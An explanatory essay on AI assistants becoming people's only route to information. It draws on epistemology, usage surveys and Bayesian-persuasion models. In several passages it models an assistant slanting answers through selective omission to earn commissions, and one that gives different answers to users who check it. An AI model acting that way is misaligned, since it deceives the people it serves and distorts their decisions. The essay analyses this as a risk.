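# AI assistants as the only gateway to information, and the epistemic independence of their users

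## What is an exclusive gateway, and what is epistemic independence?

AI assistants are conversational systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that answer questions in their own words, with or without searching the web. They do some of the work once done by search engines, reference books and the news. A gateway is any service, such as a library catalogue or a search engine, that gives people access to information made by others and selects what they see. A gateway is exclusive when its users have no other route to the information, or never use the other routes in practice.

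The worry about exclusive gateways concerns epistemic independence ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge and belief), which is a person's ability to choose sources, check a claim in a way its source does not control, and change sources when one fails. Exclusive reliance on an assistant is still rare, so most of the evidence about its effects is indirect and comes from experiments, theory, and the record of older gateways.

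### One question, two routes

Suppose a doctor has prescribed Ruth a new migraine medicine, and she wants to know whether it is safe to take for years. A search engine gives her a page of ranked links: the manufacturer's site, a regulator's notice, a hospital leaflet, a newspaper story about a lawsuit, and a forum where patients compare side effects. The ranking already influences what she reads, and the search company may have its own reasons for choosing it. But she can see who published each page. She can notice that the most favorable one comes from the manufacturer, and if the leaflet and the newspaper contradict each other, she can find out by reading both.

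An assistant gives Ruth three paragraphs. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) describes this as a shift from filtering to generation. Older systems retrieved and ranked documents and left the reader to judge them, whereas an assistant searches, selects and explains in one response. The paper also makes a much stronger claim, that language models do not track truth at all and only continue text plausibly. The first point does not depend on this claim, because even an assistant with excellent judgement would have done Ruth's comparing for her, out of her sight.

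Much of what shapes the answers Ruth gets happens out of her sight, starting long before she asks. In training, the model learned to predict text from a huge collection of documents, and the company then adjusted it with sample answers and with ratings of good and bad ones. Both what the collection contains and what the ratings reward can tilt the model's answers. Pattison, Ricks and Wihbey (2025), in *How AI-Driven Search May Reshape Democracy, Economics, and Human Agency*, argue that models favour canonical, English-language and majority views because they reproduce the statistics of their training data. Even outsiders with more expertise than Ruth see little of this process, and Pattison and colleagues distinguish two reasons. Someone who understands the architecture still cannot say why a given question brings up one fact and leaves out another (model opacity), and companies keep their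 data, tuning methods and evaluations private (institutional opacity).

The company's instructions come next. These are a block of text that the model receives before every conversation. They might tell the model to be cautious about medical questions, or to mention a partner's pharmacy. Adding one sentence can change millions of answers overnight. Some companies publish these instructions, but users ordinarily can't confirm that the published text is the one in use.

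If the assistant searches the web, it first rewrites Ruth's question as search terms. It might choose "long-term safety trial results" or "side effects lawsuit", which lead to different parts of the web. Some products display the rewritten queries. The assistant then retrieves outside documents to use in its answer. The ranking can tilt the results, and so can the index it searches, which depends on which publishers have licensed their pages or blocked access. Ruth cannot see what the index lacks, though retrieval does give her documents to check. A selection step then passes a few of the retrieved pages to the model. Ruth could scroll down to the lower-ranked results on the page of links, but she usually can't see which pages an assistant rejected.

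In synthesis, the assistant writes the answer. This stage offers the most room for slant, a systematic tilt in what an answer includes, leaves out or stresses. "Most patients in the trial tolerated the drug well" and "one patient in nine stopped taking it because of side effects" can both be true of the same trial. An answer that includes only the first statement contains nothing false, but Ruth can't learn the second from reading it. Pattison and colleagues also worry that fluent summaries leave out words like "might" and "may", so that readers take a tentative finding as settled.

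Citations help because Ruth can open the link and check whether the source supports the sentence. But they lead only to documents that were selected. If an assistant accurately summarises a lopsided set of sources, a reader who checks every citation will find nothing wrong. Pattison and colleagues add that AI summaries (the AI-written answers above search results, such as Google's AI Overviews) often omit references or put them in drop-down menus that few people open.

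Finally, the assistant may store notes about the user. If Ruth once mentioned that tablets make her anxious, its answer may be gentler. That may be kind, but it may also be why she never hears about the one patient in nine. Products often let people read and delete these notes, but they don't show how a note changed a particular answer. Ruth also learns less than she should from comparing her answer with a neighbour's, because the neighbour's answer reflects the neighbour's own notes.

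A page of links is still not the better tool for every reader. Ruth may misread a trial report or waste an evening on the forum. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, accept that people have handed mental work to outside aids since the invention of writing. They see the danger in what they call unstructured delegation, where a system takes over the evaluating and nobody has settled what the human still does. They put particular weight on source monitoring, which means remembering where a claim came from. It lets a person trace a claim to someone accountable and discount a source that has been wrong before. Someone who reads five web pages does this without trying, but three paragraphs in one voice give her far fewer cues about where each claim came from.

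### Three ways to have no alternative

Whether Ruth's assistant is an exclusive gateway depends on what other sources of information she can use. In the clearest case she has none, even if she badly wants one. For example, a government might block every other service, or her only device might answer aloud and have no browser.

A more ordinary case is the person who has plenty of alternatives but does not use them. The pharmacist is down the road and the regulator's notices are public, but the assistant is quicker and has been right before. Usage data would be needed to tell how many people live this way. This case can still be harmful, because alternatives can disappear when people stop using them. Pattison and colleagues describe the fear that publishers will lose the visits that pay for their work once readers stop clicking through. Google disputes the premise and has reported that overall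 click volume from search is stable.

Ruth may also look elsewhere and gain nothing, because everything she consults depends on the same upstream source. She asks a second assistant and reads a health site, and both agree with the first assistant. But the second assistant runs on the same underlying model or searches the same index, and the health site reworded the press release that the first assistant had found. This kind of exclusivity is the hardest to notice because her sources seem diverse to her. She has done all the work of checking and may come away more confident without having better grounds for her belief.

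The remedies therefore differ. A new competitor helps people who had no choice, but not people who would not use it. It does little for anyone if it licenses the incumbent's model. How exclusive an assistant is also depends on the question, even for the same person. Ruth can find out for herself whether the tablets make her dizzy, but not whether they cause liver damage in one patient in ten thousand.

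### Why independence is not self-reliance

Taken literally, "think for yourself" would be bad advice for Ruth, because nearly everything anyone knows rests on other people's testimony. Ruth has never seen a clinical trial. Her doctor probably hasn't run one either, and the people who run trials rely on a laboratory's word for the blood results. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on epistemic autonomy, Matheson and Lougheed quote Elizabeth Fricker's 2006 description of the supposedly ideal autonomous knower, who "takes no one else's word for anything" and accepts only what she has found out with her own faculties. Fricker rejects this ideal, arguing that a being like us who tried to live by it would be paranoid, cognitively lacking or deeply incoherent.

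Linda Zagzebski goes further and argues that a self-governing person is committed to believing some things on authority. As she summarises it in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), the argument starts from trust in oneself. I cannot test my own faculties without using them, so I have to place some basic trust in them. Other people have faculties much like mine, so consistency commits me to some trust in theirs. And some people are better placed than I am to get certain questions right. If I conscientiously judge that I am likelier to reach the truth by believing such a person than by working it out myself, I should let that person's belief replace my own reasons on the matter, rather than adding it to them.

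In *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's 2012 book of the same name, Baril finds a gap at the second step. If I trust myself because doing so spares me inner conflict, it doesn't follow that I should trust Joe, however similar his faculties are to mine. In Baril's example, the reason for self-trust is a cupcake offered to anyone who trusts herself. The objection has force if the argument rests entirely on the appeal to inner harmony. Even then, people still depend on one another for information, and Ruth has to take other people's word about the medicine whether or not the derivation works.

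Baril also reports that Zagzebski counts thermometers and GPS systems as authorities of this kind, so the account doesn't rule out an assistant. The difficulty is that Ruth must first have grounds for judging that the assistant does better than she would, and she must be able to withdraw that judgement later. Zagzebski gives the example of a church member, who may reject one teaching and stay, but whose belief in the church's general reliability weakens if she rejects teachings often. A person needs occasions for disagreement to correct her judgement in this way, and she gets few of them if she hears about the world through one gateway.

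Selecting evidence for people sometimes serves them well. Matheson and Lougheed give the example of a court that withholds prejudicial evidence from a juror, which makes her more likely to reach the correct verdict. A defender of assistants could cite this example, but the juror is protected by public rules of evidence and by lawyers for both sides, who can contest each exclusion, and neither protection exists when an assistant selects the evidence.

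Some philosophers would drop this vocabulary. Levy (2023), in *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, calls "autonomy" a misleading label at best, because thinking well about testimony means thinking with others. "Independence" can mislead in the same way. Ruth needs the people and documents she depends on to be varied and separate enough that one can reveal a mistake in another.

### When a second opinion counts

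In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the two experts' competence (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Ruth can get all five through an assistant, but if she has no other way to get them, she would have to judge the assistant by evidence it supplies.

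An assistant can leave out a source's interests without saying anything false, and those interests can matter a great deal to a reader like Ruth. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Ruth can check track records more easily. Goldman points out that a claim a layperson can't check today may be easy to verify later, as when an eclipse arrives on the predicted day. Ruth can learn in the same way that an assistant is good at train times and recipes. But she rarely gets that kind of feedback on long-term drug safety, and an assistant's success with recipes is weak evidence that it is right about a drug's effects on the liver.

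Agreement is the subtlest of the five. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, and Goldman shows why with a little probability. Let H be the claim that the medicine is safe, and let X and Y be two sources that both assert it. The weight of X's word is the probability that X asserts H if H is true, divided by the probability that X asserts H if H is false. With Y added, the ratio becomes:

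[P(X | H) × P(Y | X and H)] ÷ [P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and not H)]

If Y is exactly as likely to echo X when H is false as when H is true, the two terms with Y in them cancel, and Y's agreement leaves Ruth's confidence in H where X left it. Goldman calls such a Y a non-discriminating reflector. Y need not echo X every time; it could do so 40% of the time, provided the rate is the same whether H is true or false.

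Suppose, for illustration, that Ruth thinks a drug is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that each source calls a safe drug safe 80% of the time and an unsafe one safe 20% of the time. One endorsement should raise her confidence that the drug is safe to 80%, and a second, independent one should raise it to 94%. If the second source judges independently only half the time and otherwise copies the first, her confidence should rise to about 86%. If it always copies, her confidence should stay at 80%, even after a tenth copy.

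In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that the underlying principle, that a dependent opinion adds no support, is not always true. Suppose Ruth knows little about X, and Y is a pharmacist who repeats X's claims only after checking X's record. Y's agreement then gives Ruth some evidence about X's reliability. Goldman's formula can accommodate this, because a Y who follows only good sources will agree more often when H is true. In practice, then, the support a second assistant or a health site adds depends on whether anything in its process would have caught the first assistant's error. Goldman describes two ways that could happen. Y could reach the conclusion by a wholly separate route, such as a different experiment, or could start from X's reasons and test them against objections X never considered. Either would give Ruth an independent check, meaning evidence on the same question whose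 errors do not come from the gateway or from whatever misled the gateway.

### Degrees of independence, and the price of changing one's mind

Epistemic independence is a matter of degree. Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, treat autonomy as a cluster of features that a person can have more or less of: working things out alone, having good grounds for trusting other people, using one's own competences to reach a belief, and being conscientious about it. Their example is Agnes, who uses the writing tool Grammarly. At nine years old, she has minimal autonomy in using it. As a professional editor, she keeps a high degree of autonomy with the same software because she can tell a good correction from a bad one. The paper also describes "autonomy self-deception", in which a person becomes dependent while keeping up the illusion of competence.

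The account explains why one assistant can affect two users so differently, but it needs a supplement for questions of outside fact, where skill is not enough without evidence to apply it to. The editor can check the assistant's work using what she already knows. A pharmacist who asks an assistant about unpublished trial results is far more competent than Ruth, but may be no more able to check the answer if the assistant is their only source for those results.

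Mark Coeckelbergh also considers the effort of revising a belief. In *AI and Epistemic Agency* (2025), he borrows an example from an earlier paper about Claire, who grew up in a racist environment, believes that white people are superior, and then learns that science doesn't support the belief. He asks what happens if AI shapes the surroundings in which she tries to give it up. Someone may target her with propaganda. She may be in an epistemic bubble, where other voices don't reach her. Or the systems she uses may keep offering statistical correlations, such as between skin colour and success, without the causal knowledge that would explain them. She remains free in principle to change her mind in all these cases, but revising the belief takes more effort than keeping it, so it tends to survive.

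Coeckelbergh's argument is conceptual and mostly about social media, and it does not measure the burden on anyone. An assistant could also make beliefs easier to check. If Claire asked a decent one whether her belief had any scientific basis, she might get a clear refutation in seconds, with far less effort than a trip to the library. This objection does not refute the idea that a person can lose independence without losing any formal freedom. That idea suggests examining how much time, money and effort it takes to do something other than accept the answer.

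### Three tests

Three practical questions about a person and a gateway follow from all this, and each allows answers of more or less.

One test is whether the user can choose the assistant's sources. Ruth passes easily if she can tell the assistant to use only the regulator's documents and confirm that it did. She passes less easily if she can see the sources but not change them, and fails if she can do neither.

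One test is whether the user can check the assistant's answers by a route that is separate in Goldman's sense. A second app on the same model does not count, and neither does asking the assistant whether it is sure. The route also has to be one that Ruth could realistically use on a weekday evening.

To be able to stop using an assistant, Ruth needs a way to cancel, another place to get information, and enough practice at finding and comparing sources to manage on her own. If the assistant holds years of notes about her health that she cannot take with her, she loses them when she leaves.

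## How close are people to relying on assistants alone?

Few people seem to depend on an assistant for everything they look up, but a large and fast-growing number use one for some of it. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at the University of Oxford has surveyed this every year since 2024. Its *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), a page of research notes on that report, the polling company YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people online in each country between 14 August and 28 September 2026. YouGov used quotas for age, education and other traits rather than random sampling, and the researchers do not treat differences of two percentage points as meaningful. They compare years only for the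 six countries that took part every time.

*AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 51% of respondents in the six countries now use a standalone assistant every week. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) put the figure at 18% in 2024 and 34% in 2025. A weekly user may only be drafting cover letters, so the more relevant figure here is the 38% who had used AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024. When asked for details, 24% said they had researched a topic, 20% had sought advice and 18% had asked factual questions. Ruth's question about her migraine medicine could fall under any of the three.

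Many people also get AI answers without asking for them. In the same survey, 57% said they had seen or engaged with an AI answer in a search engine in the past week. That figure includes people who saw an answer and scrolled past it, so it measures exposure rather than reliance.

The most common reasons people gave for using assistants were speed and ease (64%) and being able to ask in ordinary language and get a reply (56%). Only 21% said they use AI because its information is more reliable than what they get elsewhere. People who come for convenience have not decided that other sources are worse, so they may still go to a pharmacist when the stakes are high. But convenience will also keep people with an assistant whose answers have deteriorated, provided it stays quick. Across the nine countries, 75% of those who had asked AI factual questions trusted the answers.

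### News is further behind

Few people yet use assistants as their main source of news. The Reuters Institute's annual *Digital News Report* is a separate and much larger YouGov survey, with almost 100,000 respondents in 48 markets (Reuters Institute, 2026). Its chapter on assistants, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), reports that 10% of respondents use them for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% call AI their main source of news.

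For now, people who use assistants for news are mostly adding them to plenty of other sources. Among the heaviest news consumers, 18% use them, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. Use is also higher in the youngest age group (17%) than in the oldest (5%).

A third of those users ask the assistant how reliable a news source is. This is odd, because readers would use those same sources to check the assistant. But the practice ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is poor and a foreign assistant may well be more independent than the local papers.

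The 1% figure comes from a survey about news and shouldn't reassure anyone about other subjects. News reaches people unasked, through television, friends and phone alerts, so it is hard to get it from only one place. When people have to look something up, such as facts about migraine tablets, they can easily use only one convenient source, and the survey doesn't estimate how often that happens.

### What the 4% figure measures

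The same chapter reports that across 27 markets, 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from an assistant to the original news source, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. The 4% is easy to misread because it is a share of respondents, not of assistant users. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* gives it in the same sentence as the share of active users who trust AI news, so most readers will wrongly conclude that 96% of users hardly ever click.

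The 4% who say they always or often click through are a share of everyone in the sample, including the great majority who never use an assistant for news and so have nothing to click. Only 9% of respondents in those markets use one. Dividing 4 by 9 suggests that about 44% of users say they always or often click through. Both numbers are rounded, so the true share could be anywhere from about 37% to 53%.

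The gap between 4% and 19% is misleading for the same reason. Far more people use search engines for news, so more people click through from them, and the two percentages don't show which users are more likely to click. The reasons for clicking are more informative. Of the assistant users who click through, 51% want more detail, compared with 59% of search users and 60% of social media users. Assistant users are more likely than either group to say they want to verify the news or learn about its source, so some of them do use the links as a check.

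All of this is self-reported, and the Reuters Institute warns that people may misremember or give the answer that sounds respectable. A nationally representative Ipsos survey, commissioned by the British publishers' association AOP, produced a lower figure. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that 26% of ChatGPT users in that survey would click at least one media link in a response, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI summary and 37% for AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Publishers have an interest in showing that AI takes their readers. The two surveys also asked different people different questions, and ChatGPT users in general are probably less interested in news than people who go to an assistant for it.

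The AOP study distinguishes people who don't click because the answer is enough for them from those who don't click because they carry on asking the assistant. Someone who asks four follow-up questions makes more effort than someone who reads one answer and leaves, but everything they learn still comes through the assistant.

### What browsing records add

Surveys can't settle how often people look beyond an AI answer, but browsing records come closer. For *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), Pew Research Center used an app to log the browsing of 900 consenting US adults in March 2025. Pew then reran their 68,879 Google searches and found that 18% produced an AI summary.

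Users clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits. They also ended their browsing session more often after a page with a summary (26% vs. 16%).

The summaries can't be credited with the whole difference, because they appeared more often on some kinds of searches than others. Google produced one for 60% of searches that began with a word like "who" or "why", but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types the name of a newspaper wants to visit its site, while someone who types "how many ounces in a cup" may never have meant to visit any site, even without a summary. Pew also ran its repeat searches in April, so some pages may have changed in between. The finding that people opened a summary's cited sources only 1% of the time is harder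 to explain away, since it doesn't depend on a comparison. But even without a summary, people clicked a result only 15% of the time, so they were already getting a good deal of information from the search page alone.

Pew's data cover summaries on a search page. The most detailed evidence on standalone assistants comes from *The New Shape of Search* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026), which uses data from a panel of people in the United States and Great Britain in February 2026. Software on the panellists' devices recorded when they sent a prompt to an assistant (mostly ChatGPT or Gemini), when the answer came, and which searches they made and web pages they visited before and after. Iannelli and Ai put these events in order and grouped them into sessions, starting a new one after half an hour of inactivity.

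In 34.1% of sessions with an assistant, the person visited no search engine or other web page. When the same people used a search engine and no assistant, they opened no other page in 19.5% of sessions. People were more likely to use an assistant alone than a search engine alone, but they still visited other pages in about two thirds of assistant sessions.

People usually read something after a search, but in sessions with assistants, reading came before more often than after. A web page preceded the first prompt in 45.5% of sessions and followed the last answer in 38.9%. This doesn't look much like people asking first and checking afterwards. Reading first may still help them judge the answer, because someone who has read the hospital leaflet before asking can compare the answer with it.

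The 34.1% figure is not very reliable. It was 50.9% in the United States and 20.7% in Great Britain, and it changes a lot with the choice of half an hour as the cut-off. Iannelli and Ai did not collect the text of the conversations, so a session with no web page might be someone asking a medical question or polishing an email. Their software missed assistants' mobile apps, and no software would record a phone call to a pharmacist. Both work for Scrunch AI, a company in the business, which does not disclose the size of the panel. The comparison with search is more reliable than the figure itself, since it appeared in both countries and again in March.

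The records also don't show people abandoning search engines. *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both* (Southern, 2026) cites a finding by the web-traffic company Similarweb that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google, though they may be searching less. Simon reports that people who use AI for information say they use search engines less than before, and *ChatGPT Access Tied To 9% Drop In Traditional Search* (Southern, 2026) describes a paper that links wider access to ChatGPT's search feature with a 9% fall in traditional searching. But Iannelli and Ai cite a large study that followed the same users before and after they took up an assistant and found no fall. The findings may differ partly because of what was counted. According to *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (Southern, 2026), one regular usage report no longer compares AI with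 search engines because its publishers can no longer do so reliably.

### How partial reliance could become exclusive

The 95% who still use Google are less protected from relying on AI alone than they may seem, because Google itself now shows more AI answers. *Пошук за допомогою штучного інтелекту від Google швидко стає пошуком за замовчуванням* (roughly, "Google's AI search is fast becoming the default"; Сизов, 2026) reports Similarweb's finding that the share of Google results with an AI summary rose from 15% to 43% in a year. Google also directs people from the summary to AI Mode, where visits grew from 126 million in June 2025 to 279 million in May 2026.

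Suppose Ruth doubts what ChatGPT told her about her tablets and turns to Google. She may well find a second AI answer above the links. If it agrees with the first, she has little reason to scroll down, even though both may have drawn on the same evidence.

Defaults could push in the same direction. A default is the service that opens when somebody types into a phone's search bar or holds down a button without having chosen one. Other services are still available, but people who value an assistant mainly for its speed are unlikely to go through a settings menu to find a rival, which is why competition regulators take an interest in defaults. In the 2026 Reuters survey, a quarter of respondents had come across AI on their devices in the past week, and 24% of those who use assistants for news gave as a reason that an assistant is the first place they go for most things. People who turn to an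 assistant first may end up using it as their only source, but this is a guess based on their stated motives, and many habits never become that exclusive.

Losing the visits that pay for publishers' work is a different kind of threat, because it would affect even people who have never used an assistant. Nation Thailand's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media* cites figures from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that traffic from Google Search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33% between November 2024 and November 2025, and by 38% in the United States. The report that published these figures did not attribute the whole fall to AI. The AOP measured an average drop of 7.1% for leading British publishers in the first half of 2025.

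Neither figure shows that any publisher has stopped producing anything, and licensing fees from AI companies might make up some of the loss. The damage would also be uneven, because drug regulators and public hospitals post their notices whether or not people click on them. The newspaper that covered the lawsuit over Ruth's medicine needs readers, and if it closes, she can't make up for its loss by searching more carefully. It was the only source on her page of links with a commercial reason to print what the manufacturer would rather she didn't read.

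Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, thinks assistants may become the default source of facts because they will get good enough. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'AI Snake Oil' author sees chatbots evolving into a 'truth oracle'*, reports a talk in which Narayanan said this was about a decade away. He argued that today's assistants search the web, retrieve documents and run code, and that the famous blunders of earlier versions have become rare. He suggested that his young children may never learn to expect invented facts from an assistant, much as people who once distrusted Wikipedia came to treat it as an authority. He expects people to take nearly all questions like "who is running for office?" to assistants and to leave contested questions to journalists.

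Narayanan added that he considered this neither inevitable nor necessarily good. His comparison with Wikipedia is useful partly because people came to trust Wikipedia without relying on it alone. Its articles have footnotes and a public record of every edit. But people don't seem to be waiting for assistants to earn that kind of trust. In the Reuters figures, only 21% give reliability as a reason for using one. Narayanan's other example is users on X who settle arguments by asking Grok, the assistant built into the site. He said they are mostly conservatives with little trust in the established media. They can already reach newspapers with a click, and better newspapers or easier links would do little to bring them back.

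## What could a single gateway do even to a careful reader?

A gateway can steer a reader who reasons perfectly, knows what the gateway's owner wants and never reads a false statement. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, proved this using a model in which a sender chooses what information to produce, and a receiver sees it, revises her beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require, and then acts. In their example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He must report everything his investigation finds, but he decides which witnesses to call and which tests to order. The judge convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and understands the prosecutor's goal and how he designs the investigation.

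### A recommendation worth nothing

The same numbers apply to an assistant. Suppose 300 people like Ruth each ask about a different migraine remedy. 90 of the remedies are worth buying and 210 are not, and the users can't tell which without help. A good purchase helps a user as much as a bad one harms her, so she buys if she is at least 50% sure the remedy is worth buying. The assistant's owner earns a commission on every sale.

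If the assistant gives no information, each user is 30% sure and nobody buys. If it is completely honest, 90 people buy. But the owner earns most from a policy of recommending all 90 good remedies and 90 of the 210 bad ones, or 3 in 7. A user who knows this policy and gets a recommendation works out her chances:

P(good | recommended) = 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5

That is just enough for her to buy. In total, 180 people (60%) buy, and half of them shouldn't have. Their gains and losses cancel out, so as a group they do no better than if they had bought nothing.

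The owner can get this result without the assistant lying, by choosing how lenient the assistant's test for evidence is. The assistant might call a remedy "supported by trial evidence" whenever at least one trial favoured it, and 90 of the bad remedies might have such a trial.

The only limit probability theory puts on the owner is that users' beliefs after hearing from the assistant must average out to what they believed before. In the example, 60% of users end up 50% sure that the remedy is good and 40% end up certain that it is bad, so their average confidence in it is 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that for any spread of beliefs with the right average, some policy produces it. The owner therefore wants buyers to be only just confident enough to buy and everyone else to be certain that the remedy is bad, because any extra confidence in either group could have been used to persuade more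 people to buy.

### What an independent check changes

Now suppose every user also has an independent check, such as a pharmacist who has read different studies, that is right 80% of the time whether the remedy is good or bad. A favourable verdict quadruples the odds that the remedy is good, and an unfavourable one divides them by four. A user who was 20% sure the remedy was good (odds of 1 to 4) would be 50% sure after a favourable verdict, and one who was 80% sure would drop to 50% after an unfavourable one.

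The owner can now aim to make users either 80% or 20% sure. A user who is at least 80% sure after hearing from the assistant will buy regardless of what the pharmacist says. A user between 20% and 80% will buy only if the pharmacist approves, and a user below 20% won't buy at all. The old policy leaves the 180 users who get a recommendation at 50%, and only half of them hear a favourable verdict from the pharmacist, so sales drop to 90. The owner would do better to say nothing, which would bring 114 sales.

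The best policy leaves some users at exactly 80% and the rest at exactly 20%. If x is the share at 80%, the average must still be 30%:

0.8x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.3, so x = 1/6

In practice, the assistant gives a glowing answer about 40 good remedies and 10 bad ones, and a lukewarm answer about the other 50 good and 200 bad. All 50 users who get a glowing answer buy. Of the rest, the pharmacist approves 40 of the good remedies and 40 of the bad. As shares of all users:

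Acceptance = 1/6 + 5/6 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 43%

Wrong acceptance = 1/6 × 0.2 + 5/6 × (0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 17%

| What the 300 users rely on | Buy | Buy wrongly | Good purchases minus bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest assistant | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| A slanted assistant | 180 | 90 | 0 |
| The check alone | 114 | 42 | 30 |
| A slanted assistant with its old policy, and the check | 90 | 18 | 54 |
| A slanted assistant with its best new policy, and the check | 130 | 50 | 30 |

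The check cuts wrong purchases from 30% of cases to about 17%. But users have a net gain of 30, the same as they would get from the pharmacist alone. They follow the pharmacist when the assistant's answer is lukewarm, and a glowing answer leads them to override the pharmacist only where doing so breaks even.

The 54 in the fourth row is what users would gain if the owner didn't respond to their checking. That could easily happen if few people check. If everyone gets the same answers, the owner's old policy remains the most profitable until three quarters of users check. Below that point, people who check do well but people who don't still gain nothing, so careful users don't protect careless ones. An assistant that remembers its users could also learn who checks and give those people different answers.

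### When a rival helps

The pharmacist in this example has no stake in the sale, but a second assistant would have an owner too, and what it adds depends on what that owner wants. Suppose the second owner sells a competing treatment and gains whenever somebody doesn't buy the remedy. The 180 users who received a recommendation see a 50% chance that their remedy is good, which is just enough for them to buy, so a little bad news about some of the remedies is enough to lose those sales. The first owner can win some of them back by giving more evidence for the good remedies. Neither owner can take back what the other has revealed, and the exchange continues until users know which remedies are good.

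If both owners earn the same commission, neither has a reason to add anything, and users are no better off with two slanted assistants than with one. The argument also assumes that each side could reveal anything the other could, which is false if only one has the unpublished trial results. In theory, though, competition can limit an assistant's slant even when each person consults only one, provided people can compare the assistants' policies before they choose.

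Adding rivals helps gradually. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models several senders who compete for one receiver's business by revealing how good their proposals are. Each sender reveals more as the number of senders grows, but they reveal everything only in the limit of infinitely many. In a laboratory experiment, *Competition in Persuasion* (2021), adding a second sender increased the information revealed and the receiver's earnings, but participants revealed less than the full information that theory predicted.

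### From one reader to an electorate

A gateway's power over a whole population depends on what else people read. Prat (2018), in *Media Power*, defines a media owner's power as the ability to make voters elect someone they would have rejected under unbiased reporting. Prat's calculation gives an upper limit rather than a forecast, because it assumes that the owner cares only about winning the current election and that the audience never switches away.

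In the simplest version, which Prat sets out in a 2015 working draft, each voter remembers one news item. Candidate B is better than candidate A, and a share σ of all honest news items favours B. The owner's outlets report only items that favour A. Let a be the owner's attention share, which is the average share of people's news that comes from those outlets. A voter remembers an honest item that favours B with probability (1 − a)σ, and B loses if this is below one half. The largest lead that the owner can overturn is then:

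Power = a ÷ (1 − a), up to a maximum of 1

This version assumes that every voter is naive, meaning that none of them allows for the slant. If only a share n of voters are naive, na replaces a in the formula. Prat estimated n at about 8.5% from the effect of Fox News on the 2000 US presidential election, when the channel's arrival on local cable raised the Republican vote by up to 0.7 percentage points. Another estimate of the channel's influence implies that n is several times larger.

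| Attention share | Lead the owner could overturn if all voters are naive | If 8.5% are naive |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 points | 0.9 points |
| 25% | 33 points | 2.2 points |
| 40% | 67 points | 3.5 points |
| 50% | Any lead | 4.4 points |
| 75% | Any lead | 6.8 points |

In the all-naive column, power rises faster than attention and becomes absolute when a source holds half of all attention. With 1% of people calling AI their main source of news, any single assistant belongs near the top of the table today, among the smallest attention shares. But this could understate an assistant's power, because people may see some of the newspapers they "read" only through its summaries. Prat notes that a news aggregator free to adjust its algorithm could influence readers as much as any other source.

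The right-hand column can't be extended to 100%, because in the formula wary voters vote as though they had honest news, and voters with an exclusive gateway have none. Even if they know the gateway is slanted, they have no way to find out which candidate is better.

Attention share also measures how much of its users' attention a source gets, which audience figures don't. In *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, a 2020 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Prat imagines a country of 20 million people with two television channels that each reach 10 million. The first channel's viewers use no other source, while the second channel's viewers use one or three others. The first channel has an attention share of 50% and the second 18.75%.

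The same essay sketches why a government might find one gateway easier to win over than many. A politician who wants to suppress a damaging story must compensate each outlet for the revenue it gives up by not running the scoop, so the total price rises with the number of independent outlets. With an exclusive gateway, the politician has only one to pay. This is a form of intermediary capture, in which an outside party gets a gateway to serve that party's ends at the users' expense.

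### Owners who sell things

Many owners care more about sales than about elections. *Why do intermediaries divert search?* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2011) describes a business that helps shoppers find stores but can make them search more than they would like. It has two reasons to do this. The extra searching brings in more money per visit, even though fewer people visit, and it influences the stores' decisions, such as their prices. *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation and Platform Competition* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2013) found that platforms have weaker incentives to divert users when they charge them for access. By that reasoning, a subscription should weaken an assistant owner's incentive to steer people, but it doesn't remove that incentive if the owner also earns commissions.

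De Cornière and Taylor (2019), in *A Model of Biased Intermediation*, study self-preferencing, where a gateway favours its owner's products over rivals that would serve the user as well or better. In their model, the intermediary owns one of two sellers and deliberately misdirects some uninformed customers to it. With these extra customers, the favoured seller gains more from raising its profit per customer. How it responds depends on how sellers in that market compete.

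If a gateway favours one of two sellers that compete mainly on price, the favoured seller charges more. Users are worse off because more of them end up with the wrong product and the favoured product is a worse deal. If the sellers are instead free websites funded by advertising, better articles attract readers and also make each reader worth more to advertisers, so the favoured site has a reason to invest in quality. The improvement can outweigh the harm of sending some people to the wrong site, so slant can leave users better off. De Cornière and Taylor call the first case "conflict" and the second "congruence".

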